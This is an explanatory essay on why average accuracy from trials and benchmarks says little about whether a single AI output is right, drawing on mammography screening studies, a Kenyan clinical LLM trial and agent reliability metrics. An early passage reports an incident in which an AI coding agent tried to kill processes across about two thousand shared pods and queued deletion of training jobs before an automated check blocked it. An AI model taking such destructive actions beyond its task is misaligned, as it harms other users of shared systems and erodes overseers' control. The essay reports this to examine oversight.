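# Aggregate evaluation versus trust in single outputs of advanced AI

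## How good a system is on average, and whether one output is right

Aggregate evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system measures how it performs over many cases, as in a clinical trial or a standard test. Developers, regulators and hospitals use this evidence to compare and choose systems. The people who then work with a system see its outputs one at a time, and they need to know whether each answer, prediction or action is correct. How far aggregate evidence can support trust in a single output is an old problem in statistics and the theory of knowledge, and it has become a practical problem in medicine and in the supervision of advanced AI.

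A hospital's AI software gives a woman's screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, a cancer risk score of 10, the highest on a scale from 1 to 10, but the radiologist sees nothing wrong in the image. Elsewhere, an engineer is overseeing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Midway through a long job, the agent proposes to shut down thousands of processes on machines that other teams share, and the engineer must approve or refuse. The radiologist knows from large studies how the software performs, and the engineer knows the agent's test scores and remembers hundreds of earlier commands that did no harm, but neither knows whether this particular output is right.

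The engineer's case resembles a real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which its model Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and most of those commands are probably routine. But an engineer about to approve a harmful command would also remember a long run of harmless approvals.

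### Accuracy as an average

Accuracy is an expected value. Let x be an input and y the right output for it, and let h(x, y) be 1 if the system gets the case right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Let D be the distribution of cases: which cases the system meets, and how often each kind occurs. *Input distribution* is the usual name for this on the input side. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), which also allows partial credit between 0 and 1, then writes overall accuracy as

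accuracy = E[h(x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

A system's average accuracy is the sum of its success rates on each kind of case, each multiplied by how common that kind is. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that suits language models, which may answer the same question differently on different tries. A model is α-correct if its output equals the true answer with probability at least α. This probability accounts for both the random choice of input and the variation in the model's answers.

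Neither definition takes into account the particular input a user has. Suppose a hospital tests its software on 10,000 mammograms, of which 9,900 come from its current X-ray machines and 100 from an older model. The software is right on every image from the current machines and wrong on every image from the older one. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but that isn't the success rate for either kind of image, and a user can tell which kind an image is because the file names the machine. At a clinic where half the images came from the older model, the same software would be 50% accurate.

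A radiologist who knew only that an image was drawn at random from the 10,000 would be right to give the software's output 99% confidence. Once she has read the label, she can no longer simply keep that number. She needs the success rate for images like this one, and which images count as similar depends on what she knows and which features matter. Statisticians call this group of similar cases the reference class.

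A system with high overall accuracy can still do badly on one kind of case. If it errs on 1% of all cases, and one kind makes up a share p of the total, the error rate within that kind can be at most 0.01/p, because the errors within it cannot outnumber the errors overall. The limit is 10% for a kind that makes up a tenth of all cases, and 50% for one that makes up a fiftieth. If a kind makes up a hundredth of all cases or less, the system can fail on every one of them and still be 99% accurate overall. A single chosen input is usually far rarer than that, so average accuracy does not guarantee a correct output for it. Amit and colleagues illustrate this with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score does not guarantee that 42 is correct.

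Bad cases often carry no label, unlike those in the invented hospital, though there may still be signs. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, build a classifier that sorts points on a plane into two classes and is more than 90% accurate on test data from the same source as its training data. They then examine its predictions for four points. The first point lies in a crowded region where all the neighbouring training examples have the same label, so the prediction deserves some trust. The second lies where the neighbours' labels are mixed. The other two lie far from nearly all the training data, and the classifier gets one right and one wrong. The correct prediction was luck, since the training data contained almost nothing to learn it from. Their motivating example is a judge deciding whether to rely on a model's forecast about one defendant when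 setting bail. The model's overall accuracy is the same whichever of the four points the defendant resembles.

Two systems can have the same average accuracy and still give different answers in individual cases. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of one language model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different configurations. When two labels differ, at least one must differ from the human label, and the accuracy figures are too close to help identify which. Even when all eight configurations agreed, their label could differ from the human coders' label, as it did on 191 questions.

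### The terms of trials and tests

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to receive an intervention or not, so a difference in outcomes between the groups is evidence of the intervention's effect rather than of who chose it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers compare AI systems' scores. Its designers often mean the tasks to represent real-world use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A benchmark score is an average over an input distribution that the designers chose, and the user's cases may come from a different one.

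Medical researchers seldom report plain accuracy for a screening test, and real data show why. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a commercial product, Transpara, on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's breast screening programme. They counted both the cancers radiologists had found at screening and "interval cancers", which were found within two years after a screening that had detected none. The counts below are for the newer version, with a score of 10 treated as a positive result.

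| | Cancer | No cancer recorded | All examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 | 778 | 11,827 | 12,605 |
| Score 1 to 9 | 159 | 104,945 | 105,104 |
| Total | 937 | 116,772 | 117,709 |

On this count the software is right in 89.8% of examinations. Declaring every woman healthy would be right in 99.2% of them but would miss every cancer. So doctors split accuracy into sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 778 of 937, or 83%. Specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 104,945 of 116,772, or 90%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that higher sensitivity can mean fewer interval cancers, and that higher specificity spares healthy women the anxiety and invasive procedures that follow a false alarm.

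Using either figure depends on knowing whether the woman has cancer, which the radiologist doesn't know. The radiologist does know the score, so the relevant figure is the positive predictive value, the proportion of positive results that are correct. It is 778 of 12,605, or about 6%. A woman with the highest possible score most probably has no cancer. Her score still matters a good deal, because it moves her from a group in which 0.8% have cancer to one in which 6% do.

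Positive predictive value depends on the population as well as the test. If the software had the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where one woman in ten had cancer, about 48% of its positive results would be correct. A positive result would then mean something quite different for the woman who received it.

The update barely changed the total number of cancers given the top score, but it changed the result for many individual women. The older version gave 90 of the 200 interval cancers the top score of 10, and the newer version gave it to 89. Larsen and colleagues found that only 66 of these cancers had the top score from both versions, while 24 lost it in the update and 23 gained it.

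When a model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its path from input to output, a radiologist can't settle a doubtful case by tracing how the software reached its score. Transpara and the large language models behind AI agents are neural networks, programs that learn their internal rules from examples. A model may print an explanation next to its answer, but the explanation is another output and may also be wrong. Users of opaque models therefore rely on the track record for much of the assurance they would otherwise get from inspecting the reasoning.

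A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed threshold of size or computing power. It notes that the boundary moves as the technology changes, along with the tools and permissions around it. As a result, the newest models, which get the hardest tasks, have the shortest track records.

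Oversight means the ways people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. It includes a radiologist rereading an image, an engineer responding to an approval prompt, and a company's power to switch a system off.

### Deploying a system, following it as a policy, acting on one output

People who ask whether they can trust an AI system may have any of three decisions in mind, and evidence that is good enough for one can be nearly useless for another.

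The decision whether to deploy a system at all concerns a population, and regulators frame it that way. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, looks for clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population", a phrase that also appears in the effectiveness rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). A device can meet that standard and still fail some patients. For AI systems more generally, Bengio and colleagues describe the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Developers or regulators can use it to decide whether the system should be deployed.

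Aggregate evidence is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether to deploy a system, but there may be too little of it. According to *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026), a benchmark is complete for a decision exactly when all situations that would produce the same benchmark evidence call for the same action. If some of those situations call for deployment and others for holding back, the score cannot settle the decision, however precise it is. In one of the paper's controlled tests, prediction ranges contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured quantity that mattered in deployment.

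A different decision is whether to follow the system as a general policy, which sets in advance how to treat a whole class of its outputs. In the MASAI trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists would read an examination, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Programmers similarly write standing rules that let an agent run certain commands without asking for permission. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one such rule by hand, and most of those users had a rule broad enough to allow nearly any command.

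Averages suit this decision because whoever sets a policy is responsible for its total results. Suppose a screening programme considers giving less attention to every examination that scores 7 or lower. In the Norwegian data, 80,483 examinations scored that low, and cancer was found in 77 of them, either at the time or within two years. The programme can weigh the risk to those 77 people, without knowing who they are, against the working hours it would save and the cancers that radiologists might find with that time.

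The remaining decision, which the radiologist and the engineer faced at the start, is whether to act on a particular output. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This duty applies however well the system performs on average, though there may be exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Anthropic makes automated approval the default but still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when these are high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

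A person deciding whether to trust one output usually knows things that an average leaves out, such as the patient's history or who else is using the machines. The harm from an error also depends on the case. An accuracy score may count deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database as one error each. Philosophers disagree about how far a good record alone justifies trusting a single output. The record matters most under reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

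The answers to the three questions can differ. The hospital with the 99% accurate software may be right to deploy it and to have its staff follow the score as a rule, but a radiologist holding an image from the old machine would still be wrong to act on the score. Conversely, a system that is usually wrong may be unfit for deployment and still produce an output that is safe to use. For example, if it proposes two factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying.

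## What a trial of a clinical AI shows about one patient

When an AI gives one woman's mammogram a high score, her radiologist can draw on MASAI, the large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening. The trial is much better evidence about a screening programme than about a particular woman, partly because it compared screening methods and partly because its results are averages across many women.

### The MASAI trial

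Between April 2021 and December 2022 the investigators enrolled 105,934 women, 19 of whom they excluded from the analysis. They followed the women for two years to measure the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

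The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The investigators had decided in advance to count the AI procedure as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the interval falls within that limit. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial leaves open whether the AI procedure prevents any interval cancers.

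Sensitivity was higher in the AI group, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Adding the interval cancers gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Women were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. This suggests that AI helped find roughly 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women whose counterparts in the control group stayed undetected during the follow-up. These extra cancers raise the measured sensitivity, but some would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and others may be cases of overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman.

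The position paper treats the extra cancers, most of them small and invasive, as a sign of real benefit. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,033 women, was more cautious about in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 60 of these with AI and 38 without it, and some low-grade ones might never progress.

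These figures describe radiologists working with the AI, not the AI's scores alone. The software, Transpara version 1.7.0, scored nearly every examination in the AI group. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists looked at these marks after a first reading without them. They could see the score throughout, and they alone decided whom to recall for further tests. The investigators hoped the score would make the radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms over low-risk ones.

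The interim figures show how much the radiologists contributed. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of these women and found cancer in 208. If they had recalled all 2,875, nearly 2,700 women with no detected cancer would have been recalled, a false positive rate of about 7%, compared with the actual rate of 1.5% over all scores. The radiologists were supposed to recall the women with the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive, and they recalled only 189 of those 490 women. The specificity of 98.5% measures how radiologists perform when they use the score in a particular routine, so a radiologist can't apply it to the score on her screen.

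### The average effect and the effect on one woman

To define what such a trial estimates, statisticians give each woman two possible outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if she would have an interval cancer after AI-supported screening and 0 if she would not. Let Y(0) be the same for standard reading. The average treatment effect is the mean difference across the population:

average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

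The last step makes a trial possible because it removes the need to observe both outcomes for the same woman. With random assignment, the AI group provides an estimate of E[Y(1)] and the control group provides an estimate of E[Y(0)]. For MASAI, the estimated difference is 1.55 − 1.76 = −0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one fewer for every 4,800 women.

The effect on one woman is her own Y(1) − Y(0). It is −1 if she would have an interval cancer only without the AI procedure, +1 if she would have one only with it, and 0 if the procedure makes no difference. Each woman went through only one procedure, so one of her two outcomes never happened. Rekkas, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and generally avoid the term "individual treatment effects" because of it. Screening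 her again by the other procedure would not supply the missing outcome, because by then the tumour would have grown or her doctors would know about it.

The averages limit how many women the AI procedure could have harmed. If the two observed rates were exact, it harmed at most 1.55 women per 1,000, because every woman it harmed had an interval cancer in the AI group. The women it helped must outnumber those it harmed by 0.21 per 1,000, the difference between the two rates. The procedure could therefore have harmed nobody and helped 0.21 women per 1,000, or harmed as many as 1.55 and helped 1.76. In the latter case, all 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group would have avoided them under standard reading. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely, but it would still leave a range like this, because each woman's outcome under the other procedure would remain unknown.

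The most harmful extreme is hard to believe, since many interval cancers don't show on the mammogram and either procedure would miss them. But some harm is quite likely. In the interim data, 92% of the women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 9, so their mammograms had only one initial reader. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A woman whose tumour only a second reader would have noticed is worse off with one reader. In the average, another woman's gain from a well-placed AI mark offsets her loss.

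Researchers have looked for such differences between patients in drug trials for longer than in trials of clinical AI. In a hypothetical example, a drug prevents a quarter of the deaths from a disease but kills one patient in a hundred through a side effect. It lowers the risk of death by 9.5 percentage points for a patient whose risk was 42%, but raises it by half a point for a patient whose risk was 2%. If four-fifths of patients are at the lower risk and the rest at the higher, the drug reduces mortality by 1.5 points on average, even though most patients would be better off without it.

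Watson and Holmes (2020), in *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes*, point out that lopsided risks of this kind are common, so the average effect is often a poor guide for a large share of patients. They reanalysed the largest treatment trial in severe malaria, which compared the drugs artesunate and quinine, and traced artesunate's advantage to its very large effect in the sickest patients. Rekkas and colleagues describe methods that have identified patients who gain nothing, or suffer net harm, from treatments that help on average. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that modelled such variation in 162 trials. They judged that 24 had found credible differences large enough to justify treating patients differently. The researchers behind these reports were looking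 for differences, so the share among trials in general may well be lower.

Rekkas and colleagues argue that when a trial admits more kinds of patient, its result holds for a broader population, but it becomes harder to tell which members of that population the result fits. MASAI had no exclusion criteria, which is useful to a health service planning its screening but a drawback for a doctor with one patient.

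### Which women count as similar

Watson and Holmes get closer to the individual by ranking a trial's patients by predicted risk and comparing the two treatments within a window around the patient of interest. Narrowing the window excludes more of the patients unlike her but leaves fewer to average over. A window that holds only her allows no comparison, because she received only one of the treatments.

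Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that an individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and that the same event has different frequencies in different classes. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable, and two overlapping classes can give different frequencies when neither contains the other. Alan Hájek has argued that versions of the problem arise under all the leading interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines it as frequency, because a probability for one case always depends on which facts about the case it takes into account.

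For the AI used in MASAI, the choice of class can more than halve the risk that a score indicates. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied screening mammograms from 24,427 women, one each, at Johns Hopkins in the United States. The software was again Transpara, version 1.7.4-A. (Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, gives version 1.7.0 for MASAI's final results, as Lång and colleagues do for the interim ones.) It sorted examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, and rated about 4% as elevated. This is a stricter threshold than a score of 10 in MASAI, which about 7% of the women received.

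The researchers divided the women into three groups: those with earlier breast surgery, those with only a biopsy clip, and those with neither. A biopsy clip is a tiny marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a tissue sample.

| | No earlier procedure | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women (prevalence) | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
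| Women with cancer who had an elevated score (sensitivity) | 49.4% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Women without cancer who had an elevated score (false positive rate) | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Elevated scores that meant cancer (positive predictive value) | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from the three above it by Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a score given cancer into the chance of cancer given the score. With prevalence p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

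positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all women who have both cancer and an elevated score. The bottom adds the women who have an elevated score without cancer. For women with no earlier procedure:

0.494 × 0.0085 / (0.494 × 0.0085 + 0.027 × 0.9915) = 0.00420 / 0.03097 = 13.6%.

For women with earlier surgery:

0.429 × 0.0079 / (0.429 × 0.0079 + 0.059 × 0.9921) = 0.00339 / 0.06192 = 5.5%.

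Cancer was about equally common in the two groups and sensitivity differed modestly, so most of the gap comes from the false positive rate. If the false positive rate for women with no earlier procedure rises from 2.7% to 5.9% and nothing else changes, their 13.6% falls to 6.7%. Ambinder and colleagues show examples of what the software marked in healthy women: a gel clip, a metal clip and a scar that had not changed since earlier examinations.

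Suppose the radiologist's patient has an elevated score and has had breast surgery. Based on the maker's guide, the radiologist would expect cancer in 16.7% of elevated examinations. Among all the women at Johns Hopkins the figure was 10.6%, and among those with earlier breast surgery it was 5.5%. The patient belongs to all of these groups, or at least to the kind of population the guide describes. Reichenbach's rule favours the 5.5%. But that figure is based on only nine cancers among 165 elevated scores, and its confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 10.0%. The surgery group also combines women who have had a tumour removed with women who have had implants, a breast reduction or a breast lift. Splitting it further would leave too few cancers in each group for a reliable estimate.

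The radiologist should therefore start from a rough estimate of one in twenty. She can then check whether the mark sits on the old scar, which she cannot learn from any table. She could not have obtained the lower figure from MASAI. The trial admitted women with a history of breast cancer and women with implants, but Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down by age, breast density and type of cancer, not by earlier surgery.

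### What the software had scored in cancers that surfaced later

Low scores can mislead too. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a different product, Vara, on past examinations from Norway. Of the 1,812 interval cancers, 625 (34.5%) had been among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, and 344 (19.0%) among the 3% with the highest. A low score still meant a lower risk. Including cancers found at screening, about one in 1,000 low-scored examinations was followed by a diagnosis, compared with nearly eight in 1,000 overall. But the low score was falsely reassuring in 732 examinations, and no one could have identified those from the score alone.

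In many of these cases there may have been little to see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, asked three radiologists to reread the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss interval cancers, mixed with normal ones. In 82 of the 119, the radiologists agreed on no abnormality that called for further tests. The AI system ProFound gave those 82 an average score of 23 out of 100, compared with 54 for the 37 in which the radiologists did see something. The same images thus tended to be difficult for both the software and the radiologists, so a low score adds less reassurance to a radiologist's negative reading than an independent second opinion would. But the overlap is far from complete. Of the 344 Norwegian interval cancers with the highest scores, both radiologists had originally rated 226 as negative.

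AI software may give a high score to an image that later turns out to have contained a cancer, yet mark the wrong spot. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, checked this for 46 interval cancers that had followed screening with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. The newer version of Transpara, 2.1.0, gave 19 of the 46 examinations scores from 1 to 7 and 17 the top score of 10. It placed marks on the 27 that scored 8 or more. The highest-scoring mark was on the cancer in 16 of these and elsewhere in the other 11. According to Ambinder and colleagues, most studies of AI in mammography count a cancer as detected if the whole examination scores high enough, wherever the marks are. A radiologist who follows a misplaced mark may examine healthy tissue and miss the tumour.

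All three of these studies scored the images afterwards, when no radiologist could act on the result. At Johns Hopkins, the radiologists had the AI's output from the start, and 18 interval cancers still occurred. The software had rated one of these examinations as elevated, nine as intermediate and eight as low. It had marked the cancer in three. The radiologists could see those three marks but did not recall the women. This is understandable, because all three scores were intermediate, and so were the scores of about a third of the women without cancer. Estimates of how many interval cancers AI could prevent are therefore too high if they assume that every correct mark leads to a recall. However, the 18 cases are little guide to how good the software is in general, because they exclude any cancer that its marks helped a radiologist to find.

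### From a score to a treatment

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, but a drug acts on the patient directly. An AI's score helps only if it changes what a clinician does. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, base their critique of AI trials on this difference. They accept that randomization is necessary for an unbiased estimate of an average effect, but they object that randomly assigning patients doesn't balance the clinicians as it does the patients, or control how clinicians behave once the trial has begun.

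Early AI trials often involved only four to eight clinicians. If the more experienced ones happen to work mostly with the AI, their skill will look like a benefit of the software. Experience can also change how much the AI helps. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote discuss, AI support helped less experienced dermatologists a good deal and experienced ones only marginally, so the average benefit depends on how many of each took part. Genin and Grote recommend randomly assigning each pairing of doctor and patient to AI support or no AI support, so that every doctor works under both conditions. MASAI came close to this by having its 16 radiologists roll a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

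Clinicians may also try harder when they know that they are being compared with a machine. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. It is difficult to hide the AI from the clinician. One colonoscopy trial tried to do so by using a sham system that drew alert boxes around bubbles and faeces, while an observer relayed the real or sham alerts with a laser pointer. Genin and Grote object that this compares doctors who have help with doctors who are being deliberately distracted, which makes the AI look better than it is. A short trial also measures clinicians only while the tool is new to them. They may later learn to ignore it or rely on it too much, which would change the average effect even if the software stayed the same.

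Diagnostic accuracy is convenient to measure, but finding more abnormalities can lead to more biopsies and surgery without making anyone healthier. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a better measure than detection counts because they matter to the women who have them. But the outcomes that Lång and colleagues list for MASAI do not include deaths. Genin and Grote also want trials to show how the AI changed diagnosis and treatment. Without that information, a null result could mean that the advice was poor, or that it was good and clinicians ignored it.

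### A language model in Kenyan clinics

A trial of a large language model in ordinary patient care ran into several of these difficulties. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult built into its electronic records. While a clinician types, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026), and the tool shows a red alert if it classifies something in them as wrong or harmful. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool and had 51 work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

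The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. Even the direction of the average effect therefore depends on which patients are compared. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest.

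The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had used the tool. But better notes do not necessarily mean better care, particularly when the tool works by checking notes. If the trial had used only these expert ratings, it would have looked like a clear success, which is the risk Genin and Grote see in convenient endpoints.

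In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 individual pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. Few trials review so many individual outputs. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000. Clinical officers therefore didn't fully follow much of the tool's good advice, which may help explain why the average effect was so small. Judging by these figures, a clinical officer looking at one red alert faces roughly a 4% chance that the advice is bad. As with the mammograms, that rate is for red alerts as a whole, and it may be quite different for a newborn or for a rare disease.

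Michigan Public describes one child whom the tool may have helped. A clinician named Njeri says AI Consult led her to a problem she would otherwise have missed, and that without it the boy "would have just gone home". She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a few patients can benefit greatly even when the average effect is near zero. But nobody observed what would have happened without the tool. The boy might have come back a week later and received the same diagnosis from a colleague.

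*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a model's effect on a single patient, because it compares two care plans for each patient at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a plan, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and they assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. The researchers can therefore see what changed in each patient's plan after the model's feedback and whether a doctor who examined that patient thought the change was an improvement. They cannot see how the patient would have fared under each plan, because each patient receives only one treatment.

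## What a benchmark score says about one run of a model

Testers can give an AI model the same task repeatedly from the same starting point, whereas a doctor can treat each patient in a trial only once. Repeated runs help testers distinguish a model that may occasionally fail at any task from one that always fails at certain tasks. The two can have the same benchmark score but pose different risks to anyone who depends on a single run.

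### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two AI agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task, so any run may go wrong. The second always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. If the testers run each task once, they will see about 80 successes from either agent and cannot tell which kind of agent they tested.

Repeated runs separate the two. Let p_i be an agent's chance of success on task i. If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs of that task all succeed is p_i^k, and the average over the tasks is

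pass^k = mean of p_i^k over all tasks.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary score. With k = 8, the first agent gets 0.8^8, or about 17%. The second still gets 80%, because 80 of its tasks contribute 1 to the mean and 20 contribute 0. Any other agent with an 80% average scores between these two figures.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe pass@k as a test of whether retrying can lead to success, and pass^k as a test of whether success is reproducible.

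| | Fails any task one time in five | Always fails the same fifth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| All 8 runs succeed (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of 8 runs succeeds (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 80% |
| Most of 9 runs give the right answer | 98% | 80% |

Running the first agent several times can therefore make up for its failures. If its user can recognise a successful run, for example because a program passes its tests, a few retries are nearly certain to produce one. If the user can't, but the answers are short enough to compare, a majority vote over nine runs raises the success rate from 80% to 98%. Neither method helps the second agent on the tasks it fails. All nine runs would be wrong, and if they gave the same answer, the user could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Voting can also lower the success rate. If an agent has a 40% chance of success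 on a task and its wrong runs all give the same answer, a vote over nine runs is right only about 27% of the time. Nor does voting help after a run has done something the user cannot undo, such as deleting a database.

The second agent's user can instead learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy does not show whether the work can be divided this way. Dividing it also requires some way to recognise the failing tasks in advance, like the machine label in the invented hospital.

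Real agents mix the two patterns. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. In one group of 48 tasks, it got all three attempts right on 31% and at least one right on 54%, so retrying would have helped. In another group of 18 tasks, it got no attempts right. For coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

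Extra runs and extra tasks answer different questions. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score, as an estimate for the wider population of tasks, as

variance = (τ² + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)/N) / M,

where τ² measures how much the success chances differ between tasks. With 100 tasks and one run of each, both agents in the example have a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 20 runs of each task, the first agent's standard error falls to 0.9 points, but the second's stays at 4, because repeating the same 100 tasks reveals nothing about how often it would fail on new ones.

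### How reliability has changed as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They divide it into four dimensions, with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task go the same way? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
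| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Tool failures, altered data formats or interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence indicate when it will fail? | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, Brier score (the squared error of the confidence) |
| Safety | How bad are the failures? | Compliance with constraints, severity of harm |

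One study tested 14 models on two benchmarks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which sets open-ended problems that take several steps and often a web search. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only modestly.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since extended the comparison to 15 agents and 24 months. Its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out after January 2026 but before the models that lead at the end of the year. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most accurate agent scores 0.77 for consistency, and one with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The overall reliability scores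 match a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so the severity of an agent's failures does not affect them.

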